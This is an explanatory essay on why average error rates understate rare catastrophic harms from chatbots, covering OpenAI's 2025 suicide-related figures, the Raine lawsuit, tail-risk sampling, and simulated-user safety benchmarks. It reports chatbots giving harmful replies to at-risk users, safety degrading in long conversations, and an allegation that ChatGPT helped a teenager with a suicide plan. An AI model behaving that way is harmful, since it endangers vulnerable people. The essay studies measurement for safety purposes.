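# Average error rates as a safety standard for rare catastrophic harms from chatbots

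## The problem: severe harm is rare, and published safety figures are averages

An AI assistant, or chatbot, uses a large language model to answer whatever people type. People ask for help with homework and recipes, and some describe thoughts of suicide, delusional beliefs, plans to hurt someone, or symptoms that need a doctor. Developers test how their assistants answer such messages and usually publish the percentage of acceptable answers. But the gravest harms occur in a tiny share of conversations, and this percentage may not show that an assistant is safe enough against them.

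An *aggregate error rate* is the share of all messages, conversations or test items on which a grader (a person or another model) judges the assistant's answer unacceptable. *Rare catastrophic conversational harm* means death or lasting severe injury that a conversation with an assistant contributed to, where such cases make up a very small share of conversations. Suicide is the main example below, but the definition also covers psychosis, violence and fatal medical advice. These cases form the *tail*, or extreme end, of the distribution of harm, and an average can hide them.

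It is hard to judge whether a chatbot contributed to a death. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Anyone counting such deaths has to decide whether the conversations made hers more likely, and a transcript alone may not be enough to tell. An aggregate error rate avoids this difficulty because a grader only has to read and mark each answer, but it measures errors in answers rather than injuries.

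### Why an assistant has some failure rate on almost any input

A language model can give different answers to the same question. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so training can make a dangerous answer extremely unlikely but not impossible. Some services discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which rules out particular texts, but the same harmful content can usually be worded in many ways.

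Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with the *elicitation probability* of an input: the chance that this one fixed input produces a harmful answer when the model is sampled again and again. If *n* messages arrive with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose each message has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 messages will then almost always find none. A million messages will produce one harmful answer on average, with a 63% chance of at least one, and a billion will produce about a thousand.

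Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that testing one answer per request can miss a lot of harmful behavior. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public test set. When the models always chose the most likely next token, four of the five gave harmful answers to at most 1.6% of the requests. The researchers then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but ended ten points lower, a difference that did not show up in the single-answer test.

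The experiment used blunt requests for harmful help, not messages from people in distress, and the models were far smaller than those behind commercial assistants. The best of the five, Olmo-3-7B, gave no harmful answer to 82% of the requests even in 10,000 tries. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers, and its results are consistent with one model being much safer than another.

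Lowering a chatbot's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, helps only partly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the safety verdict flipped between repeated runs at an average rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% at a temperature of zero. Real users also word their requests differently, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore cannot honestly promise that failures will never happen, but it can try to show how often they happen and what kinds occur.

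### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 the maker of ChatGPT published an unusually detailed set of numbers, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The occasion was an update to ChatGPT's default model, which the company had prepared with more than 170 clinicians. The figures differ in what they count:

| Figure | Counted over | What OpenAI looked for |
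|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | users active in a given week | explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent |
| 0.05% | messages | explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent |
| 0.07% | users active in a given week | possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| 0.01% | messages | possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| 91%, up from 77% | more than 1,000 hard test conversations on self-harm and suicide | answers that comply with the company's desired behaviour |
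| 65% lower | answers on self-harm and suicide in real use | answers that do not fully comply |

The first four rows describe users, and only the last two describe the assistant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Of those users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week, and 0.07% is about 560,000, the number Platformer published.

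OpenAI warned that its estimates of prevalence might change materially, and used medical screening to explain why. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, screening 10,000 people will probably find the one sick person but will also flag about 100 healthy ones. Suicidal messages are also rare, so a small change in the detector can greatly change the estimate of 1.2 million.

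The 65% figure has a different weakness. It is a relative reduction, and OpenAI gave no absolute rate, so it could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%.

A companion document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reports two more scores on self-harm. (A system card is the safety report that a developer issues with a model.) Each score is the share of answers that a grading model did not find in breach of OpenAI's policy. The score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 on conversations about the intent to self-harm, and from 0.805 to 0.890 on requests for instructions. The failure rates therefore fell by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11%. Neither result matches the rise from 77% to 91%, which came from a newer evaluation, so the size of the improvement depends on the test used.

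The 91% figure also depends on who grades the answers. When OpenAI had clinicians rate answers in these areas, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The 91% came from an automated grader, so it is not directly comparable with the clinicians' agreement rate, but the 9% failure rate is well below the 23% to 29% rate at which clinicians disagreed about what counts as a failure.

### Why 9% of 1.2 million is the wrong sum

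Many readers combine the number of people at risk with the failure rate. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and the assistant fails 9% of the time, it seems to fail 108,000 people a week. Katherine Dee, writing in UnHerd (2025), cited a million suicide-related chats a week alongside the 91% figure and concluded that even a single-digit failure rate implied a staggering amount of risk. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* presented the 9% as the share of cases in which, by OpenAI's admission, ChatGPT does not direct people to resources such as crisis helplines.

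The main problem with the 9% figure is that it comes from a *hard-case test set* of about 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI picked because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI wrote that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning the real conversations people have with a released assistant. In the system card for its next model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI described such tests as closer to a "worst case", typically very long conversations in which earlier models had already misbehaved. A set like this is useful for comparing two versions of a model, and OpenAI keeps it hard so that scores do not cluster near 100%.

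The calculation also multiplies a number of people by a failure rate measured per answer. One person may send hundreds of messages in a week, and failures may cluster in that person's conversations. A failure here means an answer that falls short of OpenAI's written standard in some respect. It need not be a missing helpline number, which is how the ABC7 report describes it, and it does not imply that anyone was injured.

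So the October figures do not show how many people received a bad answer, or that the number was small. Some better evidence came in June 2026, when Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported failure rates from real ChatGPT traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For GPT-5 Thinking, a sibling of the default model, they found 5.6 unsafe self-harm answers per 100,000 turns, where the hard-case test had given a failure rate of 5.1%. The first rate is about 900 times lower, mostly because the 100,000 turns include ordinary requests, such as those for recipes and homework help.

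If 0.05% of messages carry suicidal signs, that is 50 in 100,000, and a rough division of 5.6 unsafe answers by those 50 messages gives about one in nine. This is not an estimate, since the two figures come from different models, slices of traffic and graders. But it is a reason not to assume that the failure rate among people at risk must be far below 9%. That rate remains unknown for the October default model.

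### What a falling average is worth

People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about how to use the average. One position is that a falling error rate means fewer people harmed. If an update removes 65% of unacceptable answers, and a fixed fraction of unacceptable answers contributes to a death, the update prevents 65% of those deaths. On this view, the average is also the only thing a developer can measure. Deaths are few, occur out of the developer's sight, and have disputed causes, whereas there are billions of answers and a grader can read a sample of them. OpenAI holds a modest version of this position when it calls its measurements an important way to track direction and progress, even though later ones may not be directly comparable.

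The opposing position is that an average cannot show whether the few fatal cases are among those prevented. Dee's essay takes this view, and its conclusion does not depend on the faulty sum. She grants that not every lapse causes harm, but argues that the duty is to redesign "until the worst failures are vanishingly rare". Families who have sued OpenAI and other developers allege failures of this kind.

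Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 unacceptable answers a week, and ten of them each contribute to a death. An update that removes 65% of failures evenly across all types would leave three or four of those ten. If the update instead removed 65,000 answers that were merely cold or unhelpful, all ten would remain, but the published improvement would still be 65%.

The disagreement between the two sides is largely factual and concerns whether mild and fatal failures decline together. They might, since training a model to recognise distress should help in grave conversations as well as ordinary ones. But training may instead remove the easy failures first and leave those that arise deep in long, unusual conversations. OpenAI's October figures do not show which is true, because they do not separate failures by severity.

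A better score on a hard-case test also may not mean a lower average in real use. Williams and colleagues compared successive models on nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases the rate in production traffic changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the hard-case test matched the direction of the change in seven of them, about what chance would give. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for instance, failures on violent wrongdoing more than doubled in the test but fell by almost half in real use. This is a reason not to rely on the move from 77% to 91%, or on the OpenAI score of about 0.93 for self-harm in August 2026. It doesn't affect the 65% figure, which OpenAI estimated from real use and which better supports the first position.

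Even direct measurement yields too few events to compare models reliably. The rate of unsafe self-harm answers in production fell from 5.6 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5 to 3.7 with GPT-5.4. Those rates are based on roughly 11 and 26 flagged answers, and chance alone could easily produce that drop. Fatal cases are rarer still. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's method of replaying past conversations with a new model cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day.

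The first position is right that deaths are too few and too hidden to serve as a routine measure of safety, but it assumes that lives saved are proportional to improvements in the average, which the published figures do not test. The second position better describes what matters, but meeting its standard is harder to prove, because a developer that made the worst failures vanishingly rare could not demonstrate it with a percentage. Independent measurement would help both sides. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports broad agreement at a workshop of AI developers, clinicians and people with lived experience that developers grading their own systems against their own rubrics is insufficient.

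Other industries have long had to judge products whose worst failures are too rare to count in advance, and three of their approaches are relevant to chatbots. Product liability law allows people injured by a defective product to recover damages from its maker, and in design cases the outcome often depends on whether a safer design was feasible. Medical device regulation requires manufacturers to identify hazards, weigh the severity of each against its probability, reduce the risks, and report serious events after the device is on sale. A safety case, used in fields such as nuclear power and railways, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

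## Choosing what to count

Product liability, device regulation and safety cases all need a measure of how often an assistant fails and how badly. Whoever builds that measure must choose a *unit of count* (whether one event is a message, a conversation, a user or a year of use), a denominator, a severity scale and a summary statistic. Two developers could make these choices in good faith and publish rates thousands of times apart for the same failures.

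### The unit of count

A hypothetical chatbot has a million users in one week, who each have ten conversations and send ten messages in each. In line with OpenAI's prevalence estimates, 1,500 of the users and 50,000 of the 100 million messages show signs of suicidal thinking. The chatbot answers 300 of those 50,000 messages unacceptably, across 100 conversations with 60 people at risk.

| Counted over | Failures | Total | Failure rate |
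|---|---|---|---|
| all messages | 300 | 100 million | 0.0003% |
| all conversations | 100 | 10 million | 0.001% |
| all users | 60 | 1 million | 0.006% |
| messages with signs of suicidal thinking | 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| users at risk | 60 | 1,500 | 4% |

The rate per user at risk is about 13,000 times the rate per message, mostly because ordinary requests dilute the rate per message.

The error rate also depends on the period it covers. Suppose 4% of the people who stay at risk all year get a bad answer each week. If each week is independent of the others, 88% of them get at least one bad answer over the year. If the same 60 people get the bad answers every week, the yearly figure is still 4%.

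OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses several units. One test grades only the last answer in a fixed conversation, so a conversation passes if it has a dangerous answer in the middle but a good one at the end. Another grades every answer in a simulated chat. A third estimates the share of all outputs in real use that comply with a policy. The estimate for harassment is 99.9534%, or 466 violations per million outputs.

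Even when a test grades every answer, the share of acceptable answers doesn't determine how many conversations contain a bad one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of acceptable answers in simulated self-harm conversations fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If each conversation contains ten answers and failures are independent, the share of conversations with no bad answer fell from 71% to 35%. If failures are instead concentrated in as few conversations as possible, that share fell only from about 97% to 90%. The drop may matter less than either calculation suggests, because the simulated users were adversarial and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm answers when it tried the new model with real users.

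The same arithmetic applies to one person who sends many messages. If each message has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 300 messages is 1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰, or about 26%. An assistant that answers 99.9% of messages acceptably would then fail about one in four users who send 300 messages at least once.

If the average stays at 0.1% but all the bad answers go to a tenth of the users, those users have a 1% chance of a bad answer per message. About 95% of them will get at least one bad answer in 300 messages, and nobody else will. The share of all users affected drops from 26% to 9.5%, while the people affected get more bad answers each. An average rate per message is therefore not enough to work out how many people an assistant fails or how often it fails each of them.

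Two assistants might each fail 10 times in a million sensitive messages, Assistant A once with each of ten users and Assistant B ten times with one user. Their averages are equal, but their dangers probably differ. If a single answer can do the damage, as with wrong advice about a medical emergency, A is worse because it exposes ten people. If the harm comes from repetition, as when an assistant keeps agreeing with a delusion, B is worse. If danger rose with the square of the number of failures a person receives, B would be ten times as dangerous as A (10² = 100, against 10 × 1² = 10). Counting only affected users would make B look ten times safer, so a developer also needs to know how many failures each user received.

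### Why failures cluster

A language model computes each answer from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so a bad answer becomes part of the input for the next one. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how chatbots' behaviour changed over a conversation. One model simulated a user with a psychiatric vulnerability such as depression or mania, and another scored the chatbot's replies for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, scores rose during the conversations, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis.

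That rise alone is not conclusive, because the simulated users were told to provoke failures and might have needed several turns to succeed. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a calmer one, then continued the conversation from both versions. The next reply was less concerning after the calmer version, and the difference remained detectable over five exchanges. One bad answer made further bad answers more likely, so the failures were not independent.

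OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, a chatbot correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

Test scores are consistent with chatbots handling self-harm less safely in longer conversations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, by then an older ChatGPT model, scored a perfect 1.000 on the standard self-harm test. On a newer test made up largely of multi-turn conversations, it scored 0.849 for conversations about intent and 0.735 for requests for instructions. OpenAI also made the newer test harder in other ways, so conversation length explains only part of the gap.

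By October 2025, OpenAI was reporting over 95% reliability on a new set of challenging long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that is a relative rise in the share of safe responses, at most two-thirds were safe before the update. The two results come from different tests, which may explain why this share is so far below 95%.

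The 2026 update also dealt with risk that spans separate chats. A request that looks harmless in a new chat may be alarming given what the user said in an earlier one, so OpenAI began to give the model short, temporary notes on earlier warning signs. This is a good reason to count users as well as conversations, because counting only conversations can make one person's crisis look like several unrelated chats, most of them acceptable.

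Failures would cluster still more if vulnerable people use assistants more than others do. This is plausible, since someone who is lonely or sleepless has more reason to keep talking. In the simulations, concerning behaviour also rose earlier and more sharply when users sought dependence on the chatbot. But OpenAI's October figures do not include how many messages people at risk send in total, so they cannot confirm that these people use assistants more. A lawsuit contains a detailed account of such use, but by only one person.

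### The counts in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped him. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

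By their account, Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. If about half of those were ChatGPT's answers, he would have received the 300 answers in the earlier calculation in a single day.

OpenAI replied in court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had described risk factors going back years before he used ChatGPT, and that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) added that the original complaint quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context.

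Both sides' counts could be accurate. OpenAI's 100 referrals equal about a quarter of the family's 377 flagged messages, but that ratio does not measure how often ChatGPT responded properly. The two figures do not show whether the referrals came in reply to the flagged messages, and an answer can include a referral and still be dangerous. The number of referrals also depends on who counts them. The Washington Post, working from account data supplied by the family's lawyers, found 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*.

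Suppose graders had approved the answers to 370 of the 377 flagged messages, a score of 98%. The score would be the same whether the other seven were slightly cold replies from early in the winter or all came on the night the user died, when his parents allege that ChatGPT helped him with his plan. A large number of referrals is equally ambiguous, because an assistant that gives a helpline number every time someone mentions suicide will give it most often to the people in the most danger.

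The family's counts have limits too. A teenager already at high risk might produce hundreds of flagged messages whatever the assistant answered, so the totals cannot show that ChatGPT made his death more likely. To judge whether the assistant kept him safe, someone has to read the conversations in order and look at what it did as the danger grew.

### The denominator

To measure a failure rate for people at risk, a developer first has to find them, usually with an automated detector that has a threshold. Of the 377 flagged messages in the Raine complaint, 181 allegedly scored over 50% confidence and only 23 over 90%. If ten of the chatbot's replies had been unacceptable, all of them to messages scoring over 90%, the failure rate would have been 43% for those 23 messages but under 3% for all 377. A developer could therefore improve its published rate by lowering the threshold, which adds milder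 messages that the assistant handles well.

A high threshold has the opposite problem, because it leaves people who show their distress indirectly out of both the failures and the total. The Raines allege that an image Adam uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of warning signs. A failure rate based only on flagged messages would omit that exchange, however badly the assistant had handled it. Grading a random sample of unflagged messages would help find such gaps, though most of the sample would be harmless.

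### The severity scale

Most of the scores above do not account for severity, which can change the results considerably. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 model made 26% fewer false claims than GPT-4o, counting minor and major errors together. It also gave 44% fewer responses with at least one major error. The second comparison counts responses instead of claims, as well as restricting the count to major errors, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the difference.

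The same document reports a statistically significant fall in the model's score on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the offending outputs and judged them low in severity. They may well have been right, but readers can't check that judgment from the score.

A better scale would sort failures into *severity classes*, from minor to fatal. In a conversation about suicide, an unhelpful reply might count as minor, one that discourages the person from seeking help as serious, and one that endorses a suicide plan as potentially fatal. Graders would rate each reply by the harm it could lead to, since they seldom know what happened next.

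Graders will also disagree about where an answer belongs. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning chatbot replies were, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply was only 0.41. Small differences in average severity between two assistants therefore deserve little weight. The researchers also warn that making a chatbot more empathetic could reduce overtly harmful answers but increase emotional dependence, a trade-off that a single scale would hide.

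### Alternatives to the mean

Suppose 10,000 people at risk use each of two assistants for a week. Assistant C gives 1,000 of them a slightly bad answer, with a loss score of 1 per answer. Assistant D gives one person a potentially fatal answer, with a loss score of 1,000, and makes no other mistakes. That person is one of 200 users with psychosis, while C's failures are spread evenly across groups. In the formulas, *L* is the loss score of one user, *p*ₖ is the share of users with a failure in severity class *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that class.

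| Statistic | Formula | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per user | users with a failure ÷ all users | 10% | 0.01% |
| Severity-weighted expected loss | *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99% quantile | smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | sum of *L* over the worst 1% of users ÷ number of those users | 1 | 10 |
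| Worst subgroup | highest mean of *L* in any group | 0.1 | 5 |

D looks a thousand times better on the error rate, equal on expected loss, better on the quantile, and worse on the last two measures.

Severity-weighted expected loss is still a mean, so it doesn't show whether the total comes from many small failures or one grave one. The tie between C and D depends entirely on the weights. D would score better if a potentially fatal answer had a weight of 500, and C would if the weight were 2,000. A developer could choose weights that favour its product, or offset a new fatal failure by removing enough mild ones. People who think that no number of cold replies is as bad as a death will reject this measure whatever the weights.

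A high quantile is the loss that a chosen share of users does not exceed. The size of losses beyond that cutoff doesn't affect it, so it would stay the same if D's one failure became ten times worse. A stricter cutoff may not help. D's 99.99% quantile is also zero, because 9,999 of its 10,000 users had no failure. A developer could easily choose a cutoff just short of the point where serious harm begins.

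*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst share of cases. For D, the worst 1% is 100 people with a combined score of 1,000, which gives 10. This measure registers rare disasters, but it doesn't show how the harm is distributed within the worst share. One person at 1,000 gives the same result as 100 people at 10. The measure is also easily diluted by adding users who were never at risk. If each service gains 990,000 such users, the worst 1% becomes 10,000 people, both assistants score 0.1, and D's disadvantage disappears. The estimate also depends on very few cases, which a test may miss.

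Reporting the worst subgroup or test category can reveal failures that an overall average obscures. In simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two Grok models were about as risky as the other chatbots for users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far riskier for users with mania. On the tests for teenagers that OpenAI published in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% for self-harm but 80.8% for eating disorders, and averaged about 90% across all six categories.

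A subgroup's average can hide a catastrophic failure within it, and reporting by subgroup leaves out people who fit none of the chosen groups. A developer could also hide a badly served group by merging it into a larger one. If the developer instead splits users into many small groups, one will look bad by chance. In the simulations, each combination of chatbot, vulnerability and type of request had only three conversations.

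For suicide risk, the best single number is probably conditional value at risk over users at risk, provided the developer fixes the detector, the severity weights and the share of worst-affected users to average over before seeing the results. It would be even better to publish the underlying counts, so that readers could calculate whichever statistic they preferred. These counts would show how many users at risk received a failure of each severity class in a month, how many failures each user received, and how both varied between groups. If the measure changed, the developer would also need to keep reporting the old version so that results could be compared over time.

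## Testing how the assistant handles dangerous conversations

Before releasing an assistant, a developer has no at-risk users to count, so testers simulate them. With clinicians' help, they write profiles of vulnerable people, then have a language model play each person in a conversation with the assistant. They grade each conversation against a rubric (a written scoring guide) and combine the grades. A flaw in any of these steps can make an assistant look safer or more dangerous than it is.

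### Writing the profiles

Spring Health, a mental health company in New York, developed VERA-MH, a public test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 100 profiles. Clinicians first set the mix of suicide risk: 30 profiles at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low, and ten at none as a control group. The team then assigned traits such as age, money worries, isolation and willingness to disclose, each at random and independently. Language models drafted the life stories, and clinicians checked the resulting list.

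Random assignment covers many combinations of traits with little effort, but traits are correlated in real people. For example, an isolated person may also be less willing to talk about suicide. Most of the profiles describe people at risk, so, like a hard-case test set, they can't be used to estimate the failure rate in real use.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of danger. Of its 200 cases, 160 involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several at once, and the other 40 involve no risk. The researchers keep the test materials private so that developers can't train on them. Anyone can inspect VERA-MH, so it is easier to check than K-Bench, but developers can also game it more easily.

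Experts who invent profiles can only include dangers they have thought of. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) instead started from 18 reported cases of severe harm linked to chatbots, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. A language model summarised what the chatbot had done in each case, then wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, producing 2,160 scenarios. These are less varied than 2,160 separate cases would be, because they are all based on 18 that happened to become public.

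A gap in the profiles may only appear in real use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, who had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag later messages that contained only the code. A tester would have been unlikely to think of including such a code in a profile.

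### Simulating the conversation

The model that plays the user usually receives each reply before it writes the next message, so the conversation can develop. Without careful instructions, it plays an implausible person. VERA-MH's early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, put their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Such users probably make an assistant look safer than it is, because they state their distress clearly and welcome advice. Belli and colleagues instructed the model to match each simulated person's way of writing and to end the conversation when the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many of the simulated users then left in apparent frustration.

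Evidence that simulated users resemble real ones is patchy. Bentley, Belli and colleagues validated an earlier version of VERA-MH in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Clinicians gave mixed ratings for realism and for how well the conversations conveyed the intended level of risk. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit of nine chatbots, clinicians gave individual exchanges an average realism rating of 4.15 out of 5. The K-Bench team compared its simulated users with real people in 50 conversations and found that their language overlapped substantially. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated suicidal users are realistic.

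Most tests are also short. The nine-chatbot audit stopped after at most ten turns (a turn is one message and its reply), K-Bench stops at 20, and the VERA-MH team recommends a maximum of 30. Even 30 turns is far fewer than the hundreds of messages a day alleged in the Raine case. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, Frances (2026) interviews Monperrus and Stenqvist, two developers of a commercial stress test who want to know what happens over 20, 50 or 100 exchanges.

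In the nine-chatbot audit, risk rose in some conversations even within ten turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky, and sorted the conversations by how the risk developed. Risk stayed low in some, climbed gradually in others, rose early and stayed high in others, and rose and then fell in the rest. A test of only the first reply would miss the gradual climbs.

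These simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so the scores don't show how often patients receive bad answers. But the vulnerabilities did matter, since simulated healthy users who sought the same six things received replies that were significantly less concerning.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had a model write the user's messages in advance, following clinical accounts of how each condition gets worse. All four chatbots they tested therefore received the same messages, which makes them easier to compare. But the simulated user got worse even after an excellent reply, so the test could not show whether a chatbot had calmed the user down.

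A simulation can also leave out parts of the product. VERA-MH starts every conversation afresh and evaluates only the model's text. It would miss a failure that depends on what a user said in an earlier chat, and its scores don't account for a pop-up with a helpline number or a human who steps in.

### Grading the conversation

VERA-MH grades a chatbot on five dimensions: whether it notices signs of risk, asks about them, guides the person to human help, keeps the conversation supportive, and respects the limits of AI. The grader rates each one as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. The worst behaviour decides the grade, so 19 good replies cannot offset one that encourages a suicide plan.

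In the current version, a grading model answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, ordered from the gravest fault to the mildest. It stops grading a dimension once it finds a fault. Belli and colleagues report that this format made both clinicians and models more consistent. It also lets developers see which fault led to a bad grade. But because grading stops at the first fault, the result doesn't show whether the assistant gave one dangerous reply or ten.

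To check the rubric, Bentley and colleagues simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, based on ten profiles, with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of six clinicians graded each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

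An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians reached 0.77 with one another, and the grading model reached 0.81 against their majority grade. A majority vote is easier to agree with because it filters out one person's slips, so the higher score doesn't necessarily make the model a better judge than a clinician. The same caution applies to K-Bench, where the grading model matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%.

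All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric. The study is good evidence that such a group can apply the rubric consistently, and that a model can imitate their ratings. It doesn't test whether outside clinicians would accept the rubric, or whether chatbots that score better on it cause fewer deaths.

A poor grading set-up can make a huge test uninformative. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected 157,054 turns, and of the replies the grading model classified, it labelled 37% as making further harm more likely. But the model was given each turn without the earlier conversation, so it could not take into account, for instance, that a chatbot had given a crisis line one message before or had been agreeing with a delusion for the last ten messages. The 37% also combines results from GPT-5 and three openly available models. The study is more useful for its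 catalogue of 15 failure patterns than as an estimate of how often chatbots fail.

A grader may also favour models from its own developer. In the nine-chatbot audit, Anthropic models played the users and graded the replies, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest, at 1.02 on the audit's ten-point scale of concerning behaviour. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 for both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9. That was still better than the runner-up's 3.02, but that score came from the test run with Anthropic models, so the two are not strictly comparable.

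Monperrus and Stenqvist suggest testing a grader on conversations whose quality is already known, and trying to write bad replies that get good grades. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran the first check, and their grader separated clearly risky from clearly safe conversations almost perfectly. On a broader sample that included harder cases, its scores correlated with clinicians' ratings at only 0.49.

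### When clinicians disagree

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, published by The Decoder, reports that OpenAI's clinicians assessed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. That percentage isn't directly comparable with VERA-MH's 0.77, which is corrected for chance. If two OpenAI raters had each approved 80% of answers at random, they would still have agreed 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Without the correction, pairs of VERA-MH raters agreed about 83% of the time, because the three raters were unanimous on 336 of 450 grades and split two to one on 113.

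In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Kiana Jafari and colleagues at Stanford argue that it is a mistake for developers to treat such disagreement as noise and average it away. They asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages, then interviewed them about their reasons. One mainly wanted the answer to avoid active harm, and gave an average rating of 4.19. Another weighed safety against whether the answer would help in practice, and averaged 3.76. The third considered an answer inadequate if it ignored its own cultural assumptions or was unclear about the limits of AI, even if it did no direct harm.

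Suppose three such experts give one answer ratings of 5, 4 and 1, and another answer 3, 3 and 4. Both average 3.3, but all three consider the second answer mediocre, while the first is either good or unacceptable, depending on the clinical approach. More raters would make the average more precise without resolving that conflict. In July 2026, Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reported that experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The researchers want developers to disclose which clinical framework they used, model each framework separately, and have people review disputed cases.

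One objection is that without a common rubric, nobody can compare two assistants or two versions of the same one, and a developer could pick whichever framework suits its product. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show whether a rating reflects a clinical framework or one person's habits. In a Stanford poll of more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, ratings were almost evenly split, which partly answers this objection. But the VERA-MH results suggest that agreement improves when raters answer narrow questions about what a chatbot did.

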